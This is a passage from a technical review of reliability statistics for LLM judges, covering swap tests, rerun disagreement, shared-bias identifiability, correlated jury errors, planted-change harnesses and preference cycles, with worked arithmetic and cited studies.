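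Livingston–Lewis accuracy, from a 1995 paper, does estimate a probability, namely that an answer's observed score and its true score fall on the same side of the pass mark. It calculates this by fitting a smooth distribution to the total scores. The true score is the average the answer would get over many similar checklists, with the ten questions treated as a random sample from a larger pool. An answer that contains five of these ten facts might contain four or six of another ten. Most evaluators, however, have one fixed checklist and want to know whether the judge applied it correctly.

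Φ(λ) also treats the questions as a sample, so both statistics indicate error even when the judge made none. At a pass mark of five facts, Φ(λ) was 0.600 for the judge's verdicts and 0.543 for the error-free ones. The judge made the right decision for 92.8% of the answers at that pass mark. Across four pass marks, Φ(λ) for the error-free verdicts ranged from 0.54 to 0.68. The next table gives the Livingston–Lewis figures.

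| Pass mark | Judge's decisions that were right | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

A perfect scorer should get 1 in the last column. At three of the four pass marks, it does worse than the judge.

Livingston–Lewis accuracy can also be too high. The true score is an average of the judge's own scores, so if the judge is always lenient, the true score is too, and the leniency doesn't count as error. In a simulation without question sampling, the judge's accuracy was higher against its own true scores than against the correct scores at every pass mark.

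### Does a reliability below 0.7 mean that a model can't judge?

The objection applies to Choi and colleagues, who write that a model with a low ρ, meaning below 0.7, "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". They varied the prompt, so some of the variance in their data comes from the judge, but ρ still depends on how varied the answers are. Their statistical model fixes the variance of θ at 1. If the answers were half as far apart in quality, fitting the model would rescale them to the same variance and halve the judge's estimated discrimination, so the same judge would seem worse at telling answers apart.

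The paper's own results are evidence against reading a low ρ as a sign of an incapable judge. On SummEval's factual-consistency criterion, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest ρ of the seven judges, at 0.55, but the highest correlation with human scores, at 0.75. GPT-4o had the highest ρ, at 0.91, but a correlation of only 0.61. The four judges below the cut-off had correlations of 0.65 to 0.75, and the three above it had correlations of 0.55 to 0.67. One likely explanation is that most of the summaries are accurate. A judge that scores them correctly gives most of them the same high score, which leaves the statistical model little information for telling them apart.

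All seven judges also failed on whether chat replies were understandable. This was a yes/no question, and that scale alone can keep ρ below 0.7. McDonald's ω, another coefficient of internal consistency, was between 0.90 and 0.98 for this question across the four prompt versions, so the judges probably gave much the same verdicts each time.

On other criteria, ρ rose when the judges had five levels instead of three, and adding two levels should not fix a lack of fundamental capability. Choi and colleagues recommend adjusting the scale when ρ is low, which is better advice than rejecting the model.

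### Holding the answers fixed

One reply is that evaluators mostly want to compare judges. If all the judges score the same answers, differences between their coefficients can't come from differences between the answers. Zhu's simulations support this up to a point. On the most varied answers, KR-20 fell from 0.72 to 0.46 as the error rate rose from zero to 20%, so it would correctly rank judges whose errors are purely random. On the most uniform answers, it stayed near zero at every error rate, so it couldn't be used to compare judges.

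The reply is weaker for real judges, whose errors are not purely random. The coin-tossing judge would have higher coefficients than every honest one on any set of answers, because the "true" variance in these coefficients is whatever the judge's scores have in common, including its biases. The SummEval results show something similar. The judges all scored the same summaries, but those with higher ρ tended to agree less with people.

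Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, compared four judges on the same Arena-Hard material. The judges scored five criteria separately and then gave an overall verdict. Cronbach's alpha was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style with all four judges. But the criterion scores left 26% of the variance in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Alpha was therefore high whether or not a judge's verdicts mostly followed its criterion scores. Rank correlations between scores on most pairs of criteria were also above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished between the criteria. Feuer and colleagues treat their validity index as a property of the whole setup, including the questions and the models compared, which fits Zhu's view.

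Holding the answers fixed therefore rules out different answers as the explanation for a difference between judges' coefficients, but the judge with the higher coefficient isn't necessarily better. It also doesn't justify an absolute cut-off such as 0.7, or show that the figure would hold on another benchmark.

### Varying the prompt

Varying the prompt answers the objection that the judge has no variance of its own, and Zhu recommends it for evaluators without gold labels. In the proposed design, the judge scores the same 210 answers under three wordings of the instructions, with the checklist unchanged. Any variance due to wording can then be attributed to the judge rather than the answers.

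Zhu prefers this to rerunning the judge. In a pilot with 20 answers, two runs gave identical scores, so the rerun coefficient was 1.000 and would have been the same however inaccurate the judge was. Zhu concludes that reruns measure the sampling of the model's output and not the reliability of the scorer. I think this is too strict, because variation between runs affects users whatever its cause. But reruns miss any error that stays the same between runs, and changing the wording can reveal some of it. In one simulation, the judge was perfectly repeatable under each wording, but the design still detected the effect of wording, with an average reliability of 0.865 instead of 1.

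But three wordings are too few for a precise answer. In that simulation, the wording component averaged 0.177 with a standard deviation of 0.183 across simulated studies, and 90% of the reliability coefficients fell between 0.667 and 0.988. Using nine wordings would roughly halve the component's relative error.

Zhu did not run this design with a real judge, and calls this the study's largest limitation. The main experiment also used only one judge, and its 180 answers came from 13 questions, so its estimates are imprecise. The answers repeated the facts word for word, which probably made the task unusually easy. If all the unreadable replies count as errors, the error rate rises from 4.72% to 18.3%. These limits affect the figures for Claude Haiku 4.5, but not the argument about what one pass can identify or the arithmetic of range restriction.

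### Reporting error in score units

The remaining reply is to report the error itself instead of a ratio. The standard error of measurement is the square root of the error variance, and it has the same units as the scores. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls it misguided to use a reliability cutoff of 0.80 or 0.90 when choosing a test to measure individuals precisely, since that purpose requires the standard error. In the range restriction example, the standard error is 1 point for both sets of answers, while reliability drops from 0.80 to 0.50.

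Yagubyan's scoring experiment shows why this helps. The intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient of the same general form, was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. Scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If that figure holds for both judges, they are equally noisy, and GPT-4.1-mini has the higher coefficient only because its average scores differ more from answer to answer.

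Yagubyan also attributes 44.7% of the score variance to noise and describes this as nearly one point of noise for every point of signal. This share depends on how much the answers differ, and these were deliberately similar in quality. With four times as much variance between answers and the same noise, it would be about 17%. The standard deviation of 0.6 is easier to use. It means that a single score is uncertain by about ±1.2 points, and that two scores must differ by about 1.7 points before the gap is unlikely to be noise.

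Reporting error in score units solves the problem of the ratio, but only if the error is estimated by comparing runs, prompts or judges. An evaluator can also calculate a standard error from KR-20, by multiplying the standard deviation of the totals by √(1 − KR-20). But for Zhu's error-free verdicts this gives 2.16 × √0.477, or about 1.5 facts per answer, all of it from the sampling of questions.

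The standard error also depends somewhat on the answers, as flip rates do, so an evaluator should report which answers it comes from.

A standard error from reruns or rewordings also leaves out any bias that stays the same across them. Zhu's judge scored answers an average of 0.46 points too high out of ten, and detecting this required the correct verdicts.

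## Which measures separate random noise from systematic bias

Whether a statistic measures random noise or systematic bias depends less on its formula than on what differed between the verdicts it compares. Disagreement between identical reruns is all noise, while disagreement between runs in opposite answer orders mixes noise with the effect of order. This is true whether the evaluator reports disagreement as a percentage, as κ or as α. Varying a condition exposes the bias tied to it, but biases unrelated to the varied conditions stay hidden. Yagubyan matches remedies to sources of error in the same way: repeated runs for instability, randomised order for position effects, several judges for dependence on the judge model, and prompt audits for dependence on wording.

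### Subtracting the noise from a swap test

Suppose a judge prefers answer A with probability p₁ when A comes first and p₂ when A comes second. Two runs in opposite orders disagree if one prefers A and the other prefers B, so

swap disagreement = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂.

Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) if A comes first and 2p₂(1 − p₂) if A comes second. The average of these is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), and subtracting it gives

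swap disagreement − average rerun disagreement = p₁² − 2p₁p₂ + p₂² = (p₁ − p₂)².

For the judge with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the swap disagreement is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. The rerun disagreements are 0.18 and 0.48, which average 0.33, so the excess is 0.09. More than three quarters of the swap disagreement is therefore noise that would appear without any swap. The order effect is still substantial, because swapping shifts the probability by 0.3, the square root of the excess. If the judge can also declare a tie, the excess is half the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities of A, B and a tie.

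The test needs at least two runs in each order, or four calls per item. On a single item the estimate is very rough and can be negative, so it's only useful as an average over many items. That average counts order effects in either direction. If being shown first helps an answer on some items and hurts on others, the average can be large even when the first position wins exactly half the time.

In the MT-Bench results from Norman and colleagues, Minimax M2.7's swap disagreement exceeded its rerun disagreement by about 7 points, although the model had almost no overall preference for either position. Answer order apparently shifted its verdicts in different directions on different items.

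Many studies skip the subtraction and call all swap disagreement position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) does this for 1,120 pairs of answers, with rates of 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Noise alone cannot produce more than 50% disagreement with two outcomes, or 66.7% if ties are possible. Llama's rate is above both limits, so order must affect its verdicts, but the other two rates could come mostly from noise or mostly from order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with ties not allowed, which is above the 50% limit and suggests an order effect. Its 24% for GPT-OSS-120b is ambiguous.

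Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured swap disagreement for eight judges on LLMBar at a temperature of 0.1. It was 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and 11.7% to 14.7% for four MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, swap disagreement correlated with accuracy at −0.957, and they conclude that stronger judges are less biased but still biased.

They did not subtract rerun disagreement either, but another of their experiments allows a rough estimate of it. They sampled the same judges repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 and reported how strongly errors correlated between runs. Based on those correlations, the Qwen3 judges would change at most about 3% of their verdicts on a rerun, so nearly all of the 32% must come from order. The MiniMax judges would change at least 5%, so a good part of their 12% to 15% could be noise, though probably less at the lower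 temperature. Subtracting the noise would probably widen the gap between the weak judge and the strong ones, which supports their conclusion.

### The same test for wording and length

The derivation doesn't depend on answer order, so p₁ and p₂ can belong to any two conditions. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) applied the subtraction to the judge's instructions. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts under eight versions of the judging prompt, each run at least twice. Each outcome (a win for either model or a tie) combines the verdicts from both answer orders.

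| Change to the default prompt | Outcomes that changed | Average rerun disagreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the task as coding assistance | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points |
| Puts accuracy before other criteria | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points |
| Asks for the verdict without reasoning | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points |

More than a quarter of the outcomes changed under the accuracy instructions, but a plain rerun would produce three quarters of those changes. Without the reruns, an evaluator might attribute all of them to the instructions. The remaining effect moved the total score by only 0.49 points out of 100 because the changes went in both directions. The coding description had a clear effect on the mathematics prompts, for which it was false, but Yorke could not distinguish its effect on the coding prompts from zero.

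Rerun disagreement must be averaged across both conditions before it is subtracted from the disagreement between them. Suppose a judge gives a particular verdict with probability p₁ = 0.5 under the first condition and p₂ = 0.9 under the second. Two runs under different conditions disagree half the time, and so do two runs under the first condition. Subtracting only the first condition's rerun disagreement therefore gives zero, although the probabilities differ by 0.4. In Yorke, rerun disagreement was 5.6% for the verdict-only prompt and 21.2% for the default. Disagreement between the two prompts exceeded the default's rerun disagreement by 20.5 points, the verdict-only prompt's by 36.0, and the average of the two by 28.2.

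An excess also isn't necessarily a bias. A change from 0.6 to 0.9 may mean that the new wording makes the judge more certain of the same answer. In Yorke's study, most of the verdicts that changed under the verdict-only prompt went from a win to a tie, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The data include no correct verdicts to compare against, so we can't tell from them which version of the prompt judges better.

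Length is harder to vary because an evaluator cannot change an answer's length without rewriting it. The evaluator can instead write a short and a long version of the same content and compare p between them. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate version in every pair with equal content. It also found that judges tended to penalise obvious filler, so the result depends on how the experimenter lengthens the text. In the same study, taking the majority over both answer orders did not help judges that favoured elaboration, which found 61% of the five best answers with or without it.

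### Four invented judges

Suppose a set of answers has a true ranking, every answer has a different length, and the longer answer is better in exactly half of the pairs. Four hypothetical judges compare every pair. One makes a random error in 10% of its runs, one always chooses the first answer, one always chooses the longer answer, and one is always right. For the rerun figures, the order in which the two answers are shown varies from pair to pair but stays the same between runs.

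| Measure | Right 90% of the time | Always first | Always longer | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rerun disagreement | 18% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap disagreement | 18% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Swap minus rerun disagreement | 0 | 100 points | 0 | 0 |
| κ between reruns | 0.64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| κ between the two orders | 0.64 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyclic triples, random order | 9% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
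| Fitted discrimination (a) | finite | 0 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Reliability when run and order vary | 0.64 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Error rate that the verdicts prove | at least 10% | at least 50% | 0 | 0 |
| **Actual error rate (needs gold labels)** | 10% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Repeating the same judgments reveals the first judge's errors, and swapping the order of the answers reveals the second's. The third and fourth judges score the same on every measure that does not use gold labels, although the third is wrong half the time. An evaluator who chose a judge by these measures would prefer the third to the first. That would be a mistake, because the first judge's errors are random, so a majority vote over five of its runs would be right 99% of the time.

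The evaluator could notice that the third judge always picks the longer answer, which is a good reason for suspicion. But in another set of answers the longer one might always be better, and the same verdicts would then be correct. A judge that scores every answer one point too high is equally hard to detect, because a fitted model can absorb a common shift in severity.

### Why no statistic can reveal a shared bias

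A statistic is a function of the verdicts, so if two different states of the world produce the same verdicts with the same probabilities, no statistic or combination of statistics can distinguish them. More runs only give the evaluator a more precise estimate of those shared probabilities.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for panels of judges that give scores. They write each score as the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. If a function h assigns a number to each answer and averages zero, adding h to the true qualities and subtracting it from every judge's errors leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, suppose every judge on a panel gives three answers 8, 6 and 4. Those scores may be the true qualities, or all three answers may have a quality of 6 and the judges may share errors of +2, 0 and −2. Real judges would also disagree,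 but h shifts every judge's error on a given answer by the same amount, so the pattern of disagreement would be the same in both cases.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* gives the corresponding proof for pairwise choices and length. In its model, the log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j, shown in that order, are

θ_i − θ_j + c(x_i − x_j) + k,

where θ is quality, x is length or elaboration, c is the judge's preference for it and k is its preference for the first position. Adding δx to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c changes none of the probabilities, whatever δ is. The order term k has no such problem, because the same two answers appear in both orders, with the same θ and x.

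The study then tested whether c could be estimated from real verdicts. In 48 sets of comparisons by four judges, all values of c fitted equally well once the quality estimates were adjusted to match, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. The data did favour some values of c when the same content appeared in a short and a long version, so that length varied while the statistical model assumed that quality stayed the same. The difference in log-likelihood across the range of c tested grew from 10.8 with eight texts to 172.7 with forty.

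The statistical model can also introduce assumptions. Classic methods of combining votes assume that judges err independently, while *CARE* (2026) adds hidden factors, such as verbosity, that influence all the judges on a panel. This is more realistic, but it's still impossible to confirm from the verdicts alone that the model has attributed the right part of the judges' agreement to quality.

Verdicts alone can prove that errors exist. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses the fact that two judges who disagree about which tasks a model completed correctly cannot both be entirely right. Its alarm goes off only if the verdicts prove that at least one judge fell below a required accuracy, so it never gives a false alarm, but it may fail to go off when the judges make the same mistakes.

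*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) extends this to some errors that two models share. It pairs claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. In the paper's example, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim too. These 6 contradictions prove a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks the same as a correct verdict without labels.

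Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a tighter lower bound from such data without labels. In their tests of 15 open-weight models, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. The bound shrinks as models become more consistent, even if they don't become more accurate, so a low bound isn't evidence of few errors.

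### What labels show about repeated errors

With gold labels, an evaluator can measure how much of a judge's error recurs across runs. Yang and colleagues did this with juries, which are majority votes among several runs of one judge. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two runs on the same item. For reruns of a single judge, ρ is the share of error variance that comes from lasting differences between items, and the rest is random noise. On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for juries of Qwen3 judges and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax.

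Correlated errors reduce the benefit of voting. Yang and colleagues use a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own probability of a correct verdict, drawn from a beta distribution. Under this model, if a judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote over five runs would be right 94% of the time with independent errors, but only 81% with ρ = 0.7. In their data, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

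Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 0.078 on LLMBar and 0.093 on PandaLM, another set of pairwise comparisons. Predictions that allowed for correlation missed by 0.008 and 0.004. They fit this closely partly because the judge's accuracy and ρ appear to come from the same experiments that the model then predicts, but the comparison is still strong evidence against independence. It also used gold labels throughout. Without them, an evaluator can measure how often reruns disagree but not what share of the judge's errors that disagreement accounts for.

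Changing the judge model changes more than rerunning the same one does, but perhaps less than evaluators hope. Juries of different models in the same study also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, where each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they shared errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a larger comparison, errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. A weaker judge can therefore expose errors that a second frontier judge would repeat, although it also makes many of its own.

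*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) varied many conditions at once. It tested answering rather than judging, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from financial exams and reports. Each question also appeared in altered forms, such as paraphrases, translations and versions with the options reordered. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in 77.7% of these the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

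Consistent answers were still more likely to be correct. By their counts, 5.8% of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with 33.7% of the inconsistent ones. An evaluator who kept only the consistent answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but could not find most of the remaining errors by looking for more disagreement of the same kind.

Labels can mislead too if they are noisy. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three judges all disagreed with a human vote on 15.8% of 2,351 comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the votes may be wrong, since each came from one person and every competent judge would disagree with a vote for the worse answer. The study cannot separate these explanations. Across 23 pairs of systems, where the noise of single votes averages out, the judges shared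 only one wrong conclusion. Afrin and Shihab show that, in general, independent noise in a reference score looks exactly like an error common to all the judges. Using two references whose errors are independent of each other would remove the problem.

### Planting changes with a known right response

An evaluator without labels can approximate them by changing an answer in a way that should have a known effect on the verdict. RAND, a US research institute, released a program for this in early 2026. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4o-mini rewrites benchmark answers, Gemini 3 Pro checks the rewrites, and people can then accept, edit or reject them. The judge scores the resulting answers, and the program counts how often the judge's score matches the expected one.

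Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the four judges' average match on two benchmarks of harmful requests, FORTRESS and HarmBench, and on PERSUADE, a set of school essays scored from 1 to 6.

| Planted change | Right response | Assumption | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | Same score | The calls are independent | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
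| Blank lines, spaces or indentation | Same score | Layout is not part of quality | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | Same score | Meaning and quality are unchanged | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | Same score | The extra words neither help nor harm | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Rewrite that reverses the right verdict | Opposite verdict | The rewrite succeeded | 50.0% | 63.3% | – |

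The last test is necessary because a judge that gives every answer the same score would be perfectly stable under all the other tests. It also comes closest to using a gold label, and it depends entirely on the quality of the rewrite.

The program calculates these percentages by comparing the judge's score with the expected score, not with the judge's own earlier score, so they don't measure stability. A judge that always gives an essay a 4 when the expected score is 5 is perfectly stable but gets no credit. The results on exact copies therefore serve as the baseline, as reruns do for a swap test. Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes generally do more damage than paraphrasing. Against that baseline, this holds on HarmBench, but paraphrasing did more damage on FORTRESS, and formatting did no clear damage on PERSUADE. Most tests used only about ten items, so even large differences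 may be due to chance.

Planted changes can show whether a judge is lenient or strict, which reruns and swaps cannot. In a test with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 11 of 16 transcripts edited to break the rules and on 15 of 16 edited to follow them, so it leaned towards leniency. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned towards strictness, with 14 right verdicts on the rule-breaking transcripts and 12 on the others. But human reviewers first had to correct 14 of the 16 rule-breaking transcripts. Without those corrections, many of the judges' apparent errors might have been faults in the transcripts. Automatic checks can also miss a faulty rewrite, which can pass both the checking model and the judge if they share a blind spot.

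The direction of verdict changes matters as well as their number. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added random typing errors, informal spelling and broken punctuation to 3,822 texts about stereotype-related questions. Four judges decided whether each text supported one of two people or neither. At the intensity closest to real user text, typing errors alone changed 1.2% to 10.7% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Across the types of damage, changes from "neither" to one of the people outnumbered the reverse by up to 120 to 1. The random damage therefore had a systematic effect on the verdicts, which the flip rate alone would not have revealed. Ryu and colleagues assume that the damage left the meaning intact but did not check each text.

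A few labels can test an assumption of this kind. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* applied its correction for elaboration only if the corrected ranking matched a small set of trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. In 6,000 trials where the correction would have done harm, the rule never applied it when given ten labels. But with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where elaboration was misleading the judge.

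## Whether cycles come from random error or stable preferences

A cycle shows that a judge's verdicts contradict one another, but not why. Random error can produce a cycle if the judge has a ranking in which some answers are nearly tied, and its verdicts on those pairs sometimes contradict that ranking. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which proposes a method for training models on judges' verdicts, assumes that most cycles arise this way and uses them to identify verdicts to filter out. It concedes that preferences can be genuinely cyclic when answers excel in different ways.

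Cycles can also come from stable preferences that no ranking can express. Suppose a judge picks the more accurate answer if the two differ by at least 2 points in accuracy, and otherwise picks the clearer one. Answers A, B and C score 8, 7 and 6 on accuracy and 5, 6 and 7 on clarity. B beats A and C beats B, both on clarity, but A beats C on accuracy. This judge has no random noise, so it will produce the same cycle in every run.

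### What random error alone predicts

Suppose that a judge's usual verdicts rank A above B and B above C, and that each verdict departs from the usual one independently with probability e. The three verdicts can form a cycle in two ways. Either only the verdict on A and C is wrong, with probability e(1 − e)², or only that verdict is right, with probability e²(1 − e). The total is the cyclic share given earlier for a constant error rate:

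e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

The rerun disagreement rate is 2e(1 − e), so the cyclic share of triples should be half of that. With e = 0.05, reruns should disagree 9.5% of the time and 4.75% of triples should be cyclic. An evaluator can check this without gold labels, because the calculation uses the judge's own ranking, whether or not it is correct.

Real error rates differ between pairs. In general, the probability of a cycle is

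e_AC(1 − e_AB)(1 − e_BC) + e_AB e_BC(1 − e_AC).

If the judge prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.8 each, and its log-odds add up along the ranking, it prefers A to C with probability 0.94. The formula then gives cycles in 7.5% of passes, well below half the average rerun disagreement, which is 12.5%. The share of passes with a cycle can also be far above half the average disagreement. If the judge always prefers A to B and B to C but chooses between A and C at random with equal probability, half of its passes contain a cycle, while half the average rerun disagreement is only 8.3%. That would be strange for a judge that only measures quality, since A and C are furthest apart, but it could happen if A and C are hard to compare.

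Repeating each triple is therefore a better test than comparing totals. Two judges could each produce cycles in 4.75% of 1,000 triples, or about 48, even if the first has e = 0.05 on every pair and the second has no noise. On a second pass, about two of the first judge's cycles would recur, compared with all of the second's. Noise can also be concentrated in a few triples. If a judge chooses at random on every pair in a fifth of the triples and is certain about the rest, 5% of all triples are cyclic in each pass, and a quarter of those recur in the next.

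The repeats also need to show each pair of answers in both orders. If the order never changes, a judge that always picks the first answer will repeat all its cycles.

### The same dispute about human choices

Psychologists have argued about this question since the 1960s. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that people make "consistent and predictable" intransitive choices under certain conditions. His experiments used specially constructed gambles. He explained the choices with a lexicographic semiorder, a rule like the one in the example above, in which people decide on one attribute unless the difference is small, and then on another.

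Because people also choose inconsistently, researchers state the hypothesis in terms of probabilities. Suppose a person chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that they choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the probability of choosing A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities.

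Even a clear violation of the weak condition doesn't prove that anyone's preferences are cyclic, as *Transitivity of preferences* argues in a reanalysis of Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. Suppose a person ranks three options ABC, BCA or CAB, each on a third of days. Their ranking is transitive every day, but overall they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Tversky's conclusion remained controversial for this kind of reason. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) says that the original analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order. *Risky decision making* makes the same criticism of several later claims.

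Birnbaum's true-and-error model is meant to separate random error from stable preferences as explanations for cycles. As *Individual true and error model* (2020) describes it, a person has a true set of preferences at any given time but answers each question wrongly with some probability e, which is between 0 and 0.5 and can differ between questions. The experimenter asks each question twice within a block. Whatever the true preference is, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so e can be calculated from how often they differ. If they differ 9.5% of the time, e is 0.05. The model then estimates how often each possible set of true preferences occurs, including the two cyclic ones.

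Cycles from stable preferences seem to be possible in people but rare unless someone designs the options to produce them. Birnbaum, in *Dominance and transitivity*, had 220 people make each choice four times and found about 3% violations of transitivity. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of lotteries in which a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after they considered whether random but transitive choice could explain it.

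A person probably keeps the same preferences throughout a block of questions, but that assumption doesn't carry over to a language-model judge, which starts each call afresh. If the judge's verdicts come from several rankings, it in effect draws a ranking again for each verdict, and verdicts from different rankings can form a cycle within a single pass. For each explanation, the table gives the highest share of passes in which any one triple can be cyclic when each pass has one verdict per pair.

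| Explanation | Highest cyclic share for one triple |
|---|---|
| One ranking, with errors no more common on A and C than on either closer pair | 25% |
| Several rankings, with a new one drawn for each verdict | 33% |
| One ranking, with any error rates up to 50% | 50% |
| Stable cyclic preferences | 100% |

A triple that is cyclic in 90% of passes must reflect a stable cyclic preference, but one that is cyclic in 20% could reflect either noise or a weak cyclic preference.

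### Two older judges on AlpacaEval

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both long superseded, as judges at temperature zero. For each of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the judge compared three models' answers in pairs. The study averaged the probability that the judge assigned to each answer over four calls, two with the answers in each order. It counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. The table shows the share of prompts with inconsistent verdicts, with and without this tie rule.

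| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Lower two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Upper two close | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's 21% to 23% is close to the 25% expected from coin tosses by coincidence, because the 25% applies only to verdicts without ties. With ties there are 27 possible patterns, and the study counts 14 of them as non-transitive. A judge that chose at random among a win, a loss and a tie would be non-transitive 52% of the time, and a random judge that declared a tie 10% of the time would be non-transitive 33% of the time. Without ties, where 25% is the right comparison, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate never exceeded 2%.

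At least nine in ten of GPT-3.5-Turbo's inconsistent cases therefore involve a tie, and the cut-off can create such cases by itself. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.52, B to C with 0.52 and A to C with 0.54. These probabilities fit a single quality scale, but the rule records the first two comparisons as ties and the third as a win for A, which counts as non-transitive.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate without ties does not mean that it judged well. On more than 96% of prompts, reversing the order changed which answer it preferred in at least one of the three pairs. Averaging over the orders cancelled much of this effect and left many values close to 0.5. The small differences that remained were almost perfectly transitive. The study suggests that they may have come from other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which produces no cycles.

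GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles rose from 0.25% to 2.86%, without ties, as the three models became more similar. Random error and stable cycles explain this equally well. A judge makes more errors when answers are nearly equal, but its choice of criterion also matters most when neither answer is clearly better. The study suggests that the judge may have rock-paper-scissors preferences when answers are close.

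The results for position bias are more informative. With the three similar models, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs on 217 prompts, and its preferences were non-transitive on only one of them. On the other 588 prompts, they were non-transitive on 67, including 22 without ties. Because some non-transitive cases remain without position bias, the study concludes that position bias is not the only cause, but one case in 217 is weak evidence for stable cycles. Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with using one call in a random order, so most of its inconsistency seems to come from order effects and near-ties.

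When the study combined all prompts into win rates between 20 models, it found no cycles among the 1,140 possible triples. A stable cyclic preference by GPT-4-Turbo among the models' styles should have appeared in these win rates. Individual prompts could still have stable cycles that run in different directions and cancel out when combined.

### Cycles that survive a swap

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (November 2026) looked for cycles only after removing the effect of summary order. Four judges compared four models' summaries of 200 science articles, with the article placed either before or after the summaries and no ties allowed. The study kept a triple only if the judge chose the same summary in both orders for all three pairs. In each of the eight combinations of judge and layout, 117 to 365 of the 800 triples passed, and at most 1.7%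 of those were cyclic. Across all eight, 13 of the 2,032 retained triples were cyclic.

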